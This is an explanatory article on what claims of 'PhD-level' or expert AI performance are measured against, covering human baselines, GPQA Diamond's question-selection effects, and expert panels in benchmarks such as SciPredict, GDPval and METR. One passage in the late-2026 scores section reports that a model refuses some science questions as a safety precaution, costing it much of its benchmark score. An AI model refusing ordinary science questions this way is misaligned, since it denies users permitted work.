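# What claims of expert-level AI performance are measured against

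## What an expert-level claim compares

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the institutes that test them, often compare a system's abilities with those of trained people. They call a chatbot "PhD-level", or report that a model beats experts in biology. Many such claims rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score of 45% on a set of biology questions could be hopeless or remarkable, depending on how people do on the same questions. The human baseline is the result that people obtain on a benchmark, or that researchers estimate they would obtain. The people who sit the test to produce it are called baseliners.

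Expert baselines can be lower than the word "expert" suggests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has two private question sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. AISI puts the expert baseline at 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model that scored 45% on the biology set would be above expert level but still get most of the questions wrong.

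### Average, spread and rank

Baseliners stand in for a larger group, the reference population, such as all chemists with a doctorate or all the chemists at one university. Suppose ten chemists sit a test of 100 questions and score 55, 55, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 85 and 85. Their average is 70. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the scores spread around that average. The squares of the ten scores' distances from 70 add up to 1,000 and average 100, and the SD is the square root of that average, 10 points. A researcher who wanted to estimate the spread in the whole reference population would divide the 1,000 by nine instead of ten, and get an SD of about 10.5. A result's percentile is the percentage of a named population that scores below it.

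An AI system then takes the test and scores 78. That is 0.8 SD above the average and higher than eight of the ten chemists, which puts the system at the 80th percentile of this group. A press release could truthfully say that the system outperforms the average expert, even though the two best chemists beat it by seven points. If the ten chemists had come from a stronger department, with an average of 85 and the same SD, a score of 78 would be 0.7 SD below the average. That is about the 24th percentile if scores in that department follow the bell-shaped normal curve.

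OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, reports how a version of o1 trained for programming contests ranked against two groups of people. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a website where programmers compete, it did better than 93% of competitors. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, to which countries send their best secondary-school programmers, it ranked at the 49th percentile. The problems and rules also differed, so the difference in opponents may not explain the whole gap. Still, the two results may reflect much the same level of skill.

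### The phrase "PhD-level"

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it said the model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA Diamond, a set of physics, chemistry and biology questions. By this it meant that o1 scored about 78%, higher than the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the same questions. OpenAI added that the result did not mean o1 was "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that it was more proficient at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

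By the following summer, the phrase was no longer tied to any particular test. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that the latest version of his chatbot, Grok, was "better than PhD level in everything". In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced GPT-5 by comparing it with earlier models. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* (2025) reports him saying that GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, and that GPT-5 was the first that felt like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". At the launch event, according to PBS, he went further and promised "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), uses the vaguer phrase "expert-level intelligence".

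OpenAI cited benchmark results to support the claim, as Futurism noted, but Altman's ladder describes how conversations felt to him. A benchmark score can't settle disagreements about such impressions. The BBC's AI correspondent, Marc Cieslak, tried GPT-5 before its release and thought it "more like an evolution than revolution". Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, wondered whether the launch was mostly marketing.

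Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected the next month. In remarks quoted by Windows Central, he said talk of "PhD intelligences" was "nonsense". Current systems had some capabilities at PhD level, he said, but a general intelligence would have to perform at that level "across the board". On the facts, this is close to OpenAI's own disclaimer of 2024. Hassabis rejected the step from PhD-level performance on some problems to PhD-level performance on anything. No individual PhD holder meets his standard, since a chemist with a PhD is not usually PhD-level in law or history. An AI system that met it would match a whole faculty, so "a PhD" is an odd unit of comparison for such a system.

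In 2026, "PhD-level" often described the questions rather than the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that leading systems answer "PhD-level science questions as well as subject-matter experts". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, labels GPQA Diamond "PhD-level science questions". This usage is more modest, because a system can answer questions hard enough for a doctoral student without resembling one in any other way.

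Company leaders, meanwhile, had begun comparing models with top scientists. In January Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at Davos that models would reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years, as Fortune (2026) reported. By October *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, listed GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations". On 2 November Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI had been "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist" and that now it was mostly smarter. He named no test in the remarks reported in The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). He may be right, but the claim is harder to check than the one about o1, because researchers can recruit a few dozen people with doctorates but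 would have to decide who the smartest scientist is before recruiting that person.

### Fortnow's alternative: following a paper

Altman's August 2025 phrase prompted the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow to look for a useful definition. In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), he proposed the ability to "understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". He would expect a good PhD student to be able to engage with current research. He did not think knowledge was the point, because anyone can look things up. He conceded that "understand" is hard to define for people, let alone machines.

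Fortnow modelled his test on the oral exam in many doctoral programmes, where candidates receive a list of research papers in advance and then answer questions about them. He tried this on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not, so a candidate has to work out in what sense each is true. He found the answers a little more technical than he would have liked, but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed. He added that a good student might work harder for an intuitive grasp of the paper and later extend it.

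The trial had one examiner and two papers. No student sat the exam alongside GPT-5, and Fortnow gave no marks, so it produced neither a score nor a human baseline. That does not make his definition worse than OpenAI's, and many academics would say it is closer to what a doctorate is for. A multiple-choice score does not measure what his definition describes. But one of Fortnow's readers commented that oral exams work well for people because people cannot remember a great deal without understanding it. If a student can recite the details of a proof, an examiner can reasonably infer that the student follows the argument. The same answers from a system with a far larger memory are weaker evidence of understanding.

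Another reader set the bar higher, at a system that could write a publishable thesis under a supervisor's direction, asking clarifying questions as a bright student would. Fortnow himself distinguished expertise from the significant original research a PhD requires, and he judged that the models of September 2025 had mostly not reached that level. So within one blog post and its comments, "PhD-level" could mean being able to discuss a paper or to produce a thesis, and OpenAI had measured something else a year earlier.

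### Three meanings of "expert"

The meaning of "expert" also varies. Often it means someone with a credential, which is a degree, licence or title that certifies completed training. The people OpenAI recruited for GPQA Diamond were experts in this sense. Credentials probably appeal to evaluators largely because they are quick to check, but they show only that the holder once met a standard, perhaps twenty years ago and in a neighbouring specialism.

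"Expert" can also mean a person with years of practice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models with "PhD-level experts" in chemistry and biology, but in cybersecurity it describes expert-level tasks as ones that typically require more than ten years of experience. AISI tested the first model to complete such tasks in 2025. The two definitions can include different people. A technician with twenty years of lab experience might well answer a question about laboratory technique better than someone who finished a biology doctorate last month, but only the recent graduate would qualify for a baseline of PhD holders.

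Other claims compare AI with people who have shown that they perform well, whatever their training. For example, o1's 89th percentile on Codeforces ranks it against people who entered programming contests. Olympiad contestants have neither a doctorate nor a career, but they would probably beat most professional programmers on olympiad problems. Evaluators who define experts by performance don't have to worry that their experts are not much good, but they get a narrow group, selected for the same skill the test measures.

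### Five choices behind the claim

Anyone who turns a test result into an expert-level claim has chosen the questions, the people, the conditions, the summary and the inference. *The Benchmark Ceiling* and the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* both propose ways to make some of these choices public.

A test's designers decide what belongs in the field and how hard the questions should be. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that organisations using benchmarks to show regulatory compliance should disclose how difficult the questions are, and the credentials and pay of the evaluators who designed the hardest ones. A test full of questions that most specialists get wrong will have a low expert baseline, which a model can beat with a modest score. AISI's 38% expert baseline in biology may be an example.

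*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers chemical and biological evaluations, says developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Which model counts as the first to surpass experts can depend on who those people are. OpenAI wrote that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. Stanford HAI, which uses an expert baseline of 81.2%, instead names OpenAI's later model o3, which scored 87.7%.

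Conditions include the time, tools and number of attempts allowed to the people and to the model. At the informatics olympiad, OpenAI's contest model scored 213 points under the contestants' rules of ten hours and at most 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has developers report what resources the people in the human baseline had and how their test differed from the model's.

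Comparing a model with experts usually means reducing many results to one number for each side. Stanford HAI plots each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means a score 5% above the baseline. For GPQA Diamond, the baseline is the score of "expert human validators". For MMMU, a test that combines text with images, it is the score of the best human expert, 88.6%. A model just below the MMMU baseline may therefore already outscore every other person who took the test. On AIME, a mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. OpenAI based its statement that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the country on the 93% score.

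The inference is the step from a score to a claim about ability. The test itself is nearly enough to support the claim that a model is "more accurate than these recruits on these questions", but calling it "an expert in anything" is justified only if the result carries over to tasks that nobody tested. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond reached 93% in 2025, about 12 points above the expert baseline, but that in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got only 50.6% right, compared with about 90% for people.

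## How a set of science questions came to define "PhD-level"

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), the benchmark behind OpenAI's claim about o1, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven co-authors released it in November 2023. Every question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. "Google-proof" means that a bright person from another field should usually get a question wrong even with a web browser and plenty of time. Companies mostly quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the team picked as especially hard and reliable.

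### Writing and checking the questions

Experts in each field wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field checked them by trying to answer them. The writer could revise a question after the first expert's attempt, and then a second expert tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried to answer it, with unrestricted use of the web. Rein's team called all these testers validators. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, the expert validators held PhDs in the relevant field or were still working towards them, so the original "PhD-level" baseline included some people without a PhD.

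The team paid almost $100 an hour on average. Rein's rough budget allows half an hour to write a question, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three outside checks, for a total of two hours, or about $200 a question. The outsiders spent more than 35 minutes on each question, which Rein attributed to their own interest and to large bonuses for correct answers. The whole benchmark cost about $120,000, not counting his salary. Rein thinks a project like this also depends on experts who care about testing AI, because people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and don't need extra income.

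### The experts' 65%

Across all the questions the team collected, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. People from outside the field did so 34% of the time, nine points better than guessing.

When a validator disagrees with the writer, the validator may have made a mistake or may not know that part of the field, but the question could also be ambiguous or the writer could be wrong. Rein therefore used the 65% to judge the questions as much as the validators, since up to 35% of the questions might contain a mistake. To narrow this down, his team read all the expert validators' responses. In a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had said they made a mistake or described how they made it. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, and adding that to 65% gives 74%.

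The 74% figure estimates how often experts agree with the answer key after their acknowledged clear mistakes are discounted; nobody actually scored 74%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* misreads it as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions that they "identified as flawed in retrospect". Rein's team discounted errors by the validators, so any flawed questions are mostly still counted, among the remaining 26%.

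### How Diamond's selection rule raises the experts' score

Rein's team kept a question for Diamond if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing firm Vals AI, the team also required that no more than one of the three outsiders answer it correctly.

This is a reasonable way to find hard questions with trustworthy answers. But the same validators' accuracy on the surviving questions is a flawed human baseline, since the team kept those questions largely because these validators had answered them correctly.

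Some algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that each expert validator answers correctly with probability p, and that a share c of the errors count as clear mistakes. Both validators are right on a share p² of the questions, and the team keeps all of these. Exactly one is right on a share 2p(1 − p), and the team keeps a share c of those. On the questions where both are right, all the answers are correct, and on the ones where the validators split, half are. The validators' accuracy on the kept questions is therefore

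[p² + p(1 − p)c] / [p² + 2p(1 − p)c]

For GPQA, p is 0.65 and c is 0.25. Out of 100 questions, both validators are right on about 42 and exactly one is right on about 46. The team keeps the 42 and a quarter of the 46, or nearly 54 questions. On these, the validators were right about 89% of the time. Selecting questions this way raises their accuracy by 24 points without any change in their knowledge.

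The formula assumes that the two validators' results are independent, as if every question were equally hard for everyone. Real questions differ in difficulty, so validators tend to succeed or fail on the same ones. That leaves fewer split questions, and accuracy on the kept questions rises above 89%.

Selection has the opposite effect on the outsiders, lowering their accuracy. If each is right 34% of the time, independently of the others, and the team drops every question that two or three of them got right, their accuracy on the rest falls to about 20%, which is worse than guessing. Experts led outsiders by 31 points on the whole collection. In this simple model, they lead by 69 points on Diamond, even though the same people gave the same answers.

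The published accuracy of the expert validators on Diamond, which Stanford HAI uses as its baseline, is 81.2%, well above 65% but below the formula's 89%. The outside check probably explains part of the gap between 81.2% and 89%, because it removes questions that outsiders can answer, and those are likely to be easier for experts too. The value used for c, a quarter, may also be too low. It is the share of admitted mistakes among all disagreements, and that share could be higher where the other expert had agreed with the writer. With c at 0.56, the formula gives 81%.

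### What new experts would score

None of this makes Diamond's questions bad. The selection rule probably removed many faulty ones, so a new group of experts should do better on Diamond than on the whole collection. How much better depends on why the validators answered incorrectly.

If all the questions were sound and equally hard, and every error was bad luck, new experts of the same ability would score 65% on Diamond, the same as before. Suppose instead that one question in five has a faulty answer key. Validators match the key on 25% of those questions, as if guessing, and on 75% of the sound ones, so their overall accuracy is still 65%. Applying the same rule for the expert answers, with c at 0.25, cuts the faulty questions from 20% of the set to about 6%, because two experts seldom match a wrong key by accident. New experts would score about 72% on the remaining questions, while the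 validators whose answers were used to select them would score about 92%. The 20% share of faulty questions is only an illustration, but in both cases the validators' own score on Diamond is about 20 points higher than equally able new experts would get.

The panel that OpenAI recruited for o1 comes close to this experiment. Its members all had doctorates, unlike the original validators, but scored roughly 70%, about 11 points lower. This gap is consistent with selection having substantially raised the validators' 81.2%, but weaker recruits or less effort would also produce it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the panel's size, the time allowed or whether people answered questions only in their own field.

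OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives an "expert baseline of 70%" on GPQA, beside GPT-4's 39%, without saying whose score the 70% was. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that announcement, credits it to Rein and his co-authors. But the figures from Rein's validators are 65%, 74% and 81%, so the 70% almost certainly comes from OpenAI's panel. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* says that PhD experts achieve 65% on the Diamond questions, but that was the validators' accuracy before the Diamond questions were selected. Readers can therefore find expert baselines of 65%, 70% and 81% for the same 198 questions.

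### Four verdicts on o1

o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond with one attempt per question. Whether that beats the experts depends on the row:

| Human baseline | Experts' figure | o1 at 77.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert validators, all questions collected | 65% | 12 points above |
| OpenAI's panel of PhD holders, Diamond | about 70% | about 7 points above |
| Expert validators, all questions, admitted mistakes discounted | 74% | 3 points above |
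| Expert validators, Diamond | 81.2% | 4 points below |

Only the panel's result and the 81.2% were measured on the questions that o1 answered. The panel's result is the better comparison in principle, because nobody used the panel's answers to pick the questions. The validators themselves would be unlikely to reach 81.2% on a fresh set of equally hard questions. So OpenAI was probably right that o1 outscored typical PhD holders on this test, although it published too little about the panel for anyone to check.

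The smaller margins in the table, a lead of three points and a deficit of four, could also easily be due to which questions happened to be in the test. With only 198 questions, a model's score has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of two to three points. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, puts it at 2.6 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.7 for Alibaba's Qwen 3. The seven-point lead is less likely to be due to chance, although the panel's score has a chance error too. Scores also vary with the test set-up. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%, which is still higher than the score of OpenAI's panel but no longer higher than 74%.

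### Physics, chemistry and biology

The overall score combines very different results by subject. OpenAI reports that o1 got 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. These percentages fit a test with 86 physics questions, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, so each biology question is worth about five points of the biology score. On the chemistry and biology questions together, o1 averaged about 65%.

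Physics also accounts for most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. o1 gained 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. If physics had made up half as large a share of the benchmark, with the other subjects in the same proportion to each other, o1 would have scored about 71%, roughly level with the experts.

OpenAI broke down the models' scores by subject but not the panel's, so chemists may not have beaten o1 at chemistry, which may have been the hardest subject for people too. But o1's scores varied too much across the sciences for "PhD-level accuracy" to describe a steady level of ability. OpenAI's caveat about "some problems" fits these scores, though it would have been more informative if it had mentioned physics.

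### Scores in late 2026

The choice between 70% and 81% no longer matters for judging leading models, which score well above both. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92% in December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated", after what it considered remarkable staying power. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions, and said it had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. Its top ten models were less than five questions apart. By late November, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers.

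One of those high scores, the 93.18% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, depended on help from an older model. Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety precaution, and Vals AI passed those questions to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that if the refusals count as failures, Fable 5 drops to 55.56% and 94th place. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the right answer to about 74 of the 198 questions. The lower score would put Fable 5 below every expert baseline in the table, but it would be a poor guide to how much science the model knows.

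### Faulty questions and the ceiling

If some answer keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge will score less than 100%. Rein treated expert agreement, which was 74% on the whole collection, as an estimate of that ceiling. He argued that a benchmark remains useful up to its ceiling even if a large share of the questions above it are faulty.

Rein could say only that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound. A faulty question gets in when validators agree with an incorrect answer key, or choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Rein guessed that this was rare and that the highest achievable score on Diamond was therefore close to 100%, but he had not measured it. He thought that measuring it would require the writer and validators to talk through every question together.

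*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) offers indirect evidence about errors in Diamond's answer key. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The audit looked for questions on which weak models answer almost at random while strong models agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered, or 3.6%. The rate across all the audited benchmarks was 4.6%, so Diamond looks slightly cleaner than average.

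Those six keys may still be right. GPQA's question writers designed the wrong options to be tempting, and strong models could all be choosing the same wrong one. But if the keys are wrong, and the rest of Diamond is similar, a model that gets the science right every time would score about 96%, as GPT-6 Astra does now. Its score alone doesn't show whether its seven or so misses come from gaps in its knowledge or errors in the key.

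A model can even score above the ceiling if it guesses the intended answers to flawed questions. Rein discussed a physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state. A validator pointed out that the wording was wrong, because these operators belong to the process, not the state. One of the formulas was also wrong. A physicist who later contacted Rein could still work out which option the writer intended. Rein concluded that models near the top of the scale increasingly gain their extra points by predicting question writers' mistakes. He considered this a real skill, and in many jobs it is, but "PhD-level science" suggests a different one.

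### FrontierScience and the missing human score

OpenAI responded to saturation with FrontierScience, which it announced in December 2025 as a test of "expert-level" scientific reasoning. The test has more than 700 questions, and OpenAI has published 160 of them. Of these, 100 are short-answer problems in the style of the international science olympiads, written with 42 former medallists and national team coaches. The other 60 are research tasks that 45 scientists designed to take a researcher at least three to five hours. An AI grader scores each research answer out of ten against a list of criteria, and seven points count as a success. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks.

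There are no human scores to compare with these. Wang and colleagues write that they "did not perform human baselining" and leave it to future work. "Expert-level" here describes the people who wrote the questions and the difficulty they aimed for. OpenAI's account of the experts behind the research tasks is also inconsistent. It says that they all hold a relevant PhD, but also that some were doctoral candidates, who do not have one yet.

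The 25% is hard to interpret without a human baseline. The tasks come from their writers' own research specialities, and a good chemist from a neighbouring speciality might do no better. Wang and colleagues suggest finding specialists for each problem and working out a consensus answer from them. At the rate Rein's team paid, one attempt by one specialist at each of the 60 tasks would cost about $18,000 to $30,000. OpenAI should be able to afford this but could have trouble finding the right people.

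Item selection would affect that comparison too, this time in favour of the humans. While writing FrontierScience, the contributors tried draft questions on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or changed those the models handled well. Wang and colleagues expect this to bias the test against those models relative to others. The same reasoning that applies to Diamond implies that the models failed some of the remaining questions partly through bad luck. People who took no part in the selection would not have that disadvantage, so a narrow human win over the same models would not mean much.

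Epoch AI points to ways of testing models beyond the GPQA format. Its own FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve when it chose them, so progress on them can be measured without an expert score for comparison. Another approach is to enter AI systems in contests where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Several hundred teenagers had already sat the exam, so nobody had to recruit people for a human baseline.

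## Who is recruited to stand for the experts

OpenAI said little about the panel behind its o1 claim except that its members had PhDs. Other teams have published more about the people they relied on, including how many there were, what qualified them and sometimes which countries they came from. The most familiar requirement is a doctorate, but evaluators have also chosen people by university, years in a job, contest results and, in one case, enthusiasm for poetry.

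### Degrees and universities

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested how well human experts and AI models could predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training. One group of experts wrote the questions and a separate group answered them.

The team describes the second group, the baseliners, only in percentages, but all of the percentages fit a panel of 39 people. If there were 39, then 29 held doctorates, seven had a master's degree and three had a bachelor's. Thirteen came from the United States, seven from Argentina, six from the United Kingdom, three from Mexico and two from Colombia, which leaves eight from elsewhere. A smaller share of the question writers, 54.5%, held a doctorate. They also came from a different mix of countries,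 with 14.3% from the United States and 14.3% from India.

SciPredict maps its baseliners by country of origin, which may differ from where they studied or where they work. About a third came from the United States and nearly a third from three Latin American countries, so they are not a cross-section of the world's scientists.

The panel predicted about 20% of the results correctly, and the models between 14% and 26%. The panel's scores by subject (26 of 100 in physics, 47 of 203 in biology and 9 of 102 in chemistry) are consistent with one human answer per question, or about ten questions for each of the 39 members. That is too few to tell much about any one member's accuracy, though the panel's average is still informative.

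ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, put more weight on its experts' institutional affiliations. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 61% of its contributors are affiliated with China's leading research universities (those in the state programmes Project 985 and Project 211) or with elite specialist universities. More than 200 others came from well-known institutions abroad. Every contributor had at least three years of practical experience, and together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Candidates also had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task.

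This group is far larger and more carefully screened than SciPredict's, but its members wrote the benchmark's 1,346 tasks, in fields such as finance, law and medicine, and the criteria for marking the answers. They did not serve as baseliners, and Liu and colleagues report scores for models only. The best model earned 66% of the available marks, which they take as evidence of a significant "expert-gap". However, they measured the gap between the model and full marks, and a good lawyer given someone else's legal task might not get full marks either without seeing the 15 or more criteria used to mark it.

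Each task came with a reference answer written by an expert, so ByteDance could estimate how well experts would score by having graders mark those answers against the criteria. The scores would be too high, because the criteria were partly based on the same answers. It would be better to give each task to a second expert from the same field.

### Years in the job

For GDPval, a test built from office work in 44 occupations, OpenAI selected experts by experience rather than degrees. It required at least four years in the occupation, and the experts it recruited had 14 years on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Candidates needed a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. They then had to get through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Candidates who meet these requirements have done well at work, so the typical GDPval expert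 is probably better than the typical member of the occupation.

The reference population is close to the professional workforce of the United States. OpenAI selected the industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each industry. The experts' former employers are mainly American, with exceptions such as the BBC, Barclays and Samsung. They range from Goldman Sachs and Apple to Kmart and Budget Rent a Car, which is a better mix than elite firms alone.

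GDPval compares models' work directly with experts' work rather than using a human exam score. An expert supplies a real piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and instructions for producing it, which a model then follows. Other professionals from the same occupation rank the results without being told which is which, spending over an hour on each comparison. In October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

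On each task, the model is compared with one person, who also set the task. That person knows the client, the office and the purpose of the work, and another accountant or nurse might have produced something worse. A model that wins half of these comparisons has matched well-regarded professionals on work they know well, which is more impressive than matching the average professional.

METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, bases its time-horizon estimates on the working times of contractors it calls baseliners. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the baseliners are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and those who do the software tasks have more.

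METR, OpenAI and AISI, the British institute, use "human expert" for people with different amounts of experience. The average expert in OpenAI's GDPval has nearly three times as much experience as the average METR baseliner. AISI describes expert-level cybersecurity tasks as typically needing more than ten years of experience, well above the METR average. METR's baseliners may be no worse at the tasks, though, because five years is a long time in machine learning and a graduate of a top university may have started from a higher level.

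### Contestants and enthusiasts

Contests save evaluators the trouble of recruiting. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) compares models with the people who enter the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, run by a Japanese company. In problems such as planning delivery routes, nobody can compute the perfect answer, so entrants compete to find the best one they can. Each contest attracts around 1,000 people, and more than 6,000 took part over two years. The longer contests last a week or two, and hiring that many programmers for that long would be too expensive for a research team.

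AtCoder rates entrants on their results across contests. Ratings based on only a few contests tend to be too low, so Imajuku and colleagues rank models against people who have entered at least five. This is sensible, but it narrows the reference population from everyone who has tried the contests to those who kept entering, which excludes people who did badly once and gave up.

A model can get two quite different ranks against the same people. OpenAI's o4-mini had an AtCoder rating in the top 11.8%, but its average performance across the contests was only in the top 22.3%. AtCoder designed the rating to reward a contestant's best results without punishing bad ones, so that people would not be afraid to enter. This favours a model that is very good at a few kinds of problem and mediocre at the rest. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using the average to judge AI, and they are probably right.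 Both figures rank the model only against AtCoder contestants, and most professional programmers have never entered.

*Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on classical Chinese poetry, using new poems in the old forms so that models could not recite the answers from memory. Its ten "Human Experts", as the researchers labelled them, were poetry enthusiasts from top universities, who each answered 80 questions for more than the local minimum wage. The only screening the paper describes relied on self-report and checked that the enthusiasts had not already seen the poems.

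Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested poetry enthusiasts and also "Human Players", casual volunteers with university degrees who treated the questions as a game. When asked to name the traditional form of a poem from part of its text, the enthusiasts were right 88% of the time and the volunteers 46.5%. When matching the two halves of a couplet, the enthusiasts scored 97% and the volunteers 85%. The enthusiasts clearly know things that other educated people don't, but professional poets or scholars of Tang verse might know a good deal more. Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that testing professional poets would help to find the upper limit of human performance.

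Ten people are also too few to distinguish reliably between close scores. On the hardest task, putting the eight shuffled lines of a poem back in order, the enthusiasts averaged 48% and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 36%. But one enthusiast solved eight of the ten poems and another solved only one, so their average has a standard error of about seven points. The model's score has a standard error of about five. The enthusiasts were probably better, but a different ten could have only matched the model. One of the paper's tables also lists 36.6% as the experts' score on this task without hints, but the full results list that figure as the casual players' score.

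### Matching people to questions

A virologist who studies influenza may be of little help with a question about herpesviruses, so an expert panel's score in a broad field depends on who answers which questions. On a test covering ten specialities, for example, every specialist might answer 50% of the questions correctly in their own speciality and 20% in the other nine. The panel would average 23% if everyone answered every question, but 50% if each person answered only the questions in their own speciality. A model that scored 35% would therefore beat the experts only if everyone answered every question.

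The Virology Capabilities Test uses the second arrangement. It covers how to carry out and troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model, 172 of the test's 279 questions include images. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Guessing succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,000 with ten, so low scores are normal.

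The virologists who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model did better than 94% of them even within their own sub-areas. This is a much stronger claim than beating virologists on virology in general, because their lower scores can't be explained by questions outside their field. If the model was scored on the same questions as each virologist, the comparison also accounts for any differences in difficulty between specialities.

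The same approach gives a low expert score on a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because someone might use them in a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* cites the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as saying that a score of 31% is above the median expert, even though the experts answered questions tailored to their own areas. So at least half of these experts got most of their questions wrong. The format makes it easy to lose marks, and practical troubleshooting often depends on having met a particular problem before.

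Matching questions to specialists produces a baseline that describes a team rather than any individual. If influenza specialists answer the influenza questions and herpes specialists the herpes questions, a model that equals their combined score has the depth of each specialist and the breadth of all of them. Someone who wants to know whether a model could replace one virologist might reasonably prefer the unmatched score, even though it is low. For judging how much dangerous help a model could give, the matched score seems better, because a person with bad intentions would care about the model's answer to one specific problem.

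It is hard to judge how closely a team matched its experts to its questions without a list of their fields. SciPredict reports assigning questions by active research expertise in 33 subfields, and it includes a table of the fields drawn on for each one. The table lists zoology under quantum and atomic physics, and "Digital Technologies Applied To Education" under polymer chemistry. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a physicist who later moved into zoology, but the team had only seven people whose main field was physics to cover nine subfields of physics, so it can't have had much choice.

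The panel was right only 9% of the time in chemistry. The models also tended to score lowest in chemistry, and poor matching can't explain their results, which suggests that the chemistry questions were harder. But the drop was especially steep for people, so poor matching might also have contributed.

### Difficulty that nobody measured

Some of the hardest benchmarks have no baseliners. Their question writers estimate how long an expert would need to answer each question, and this estimate replaces a human score.

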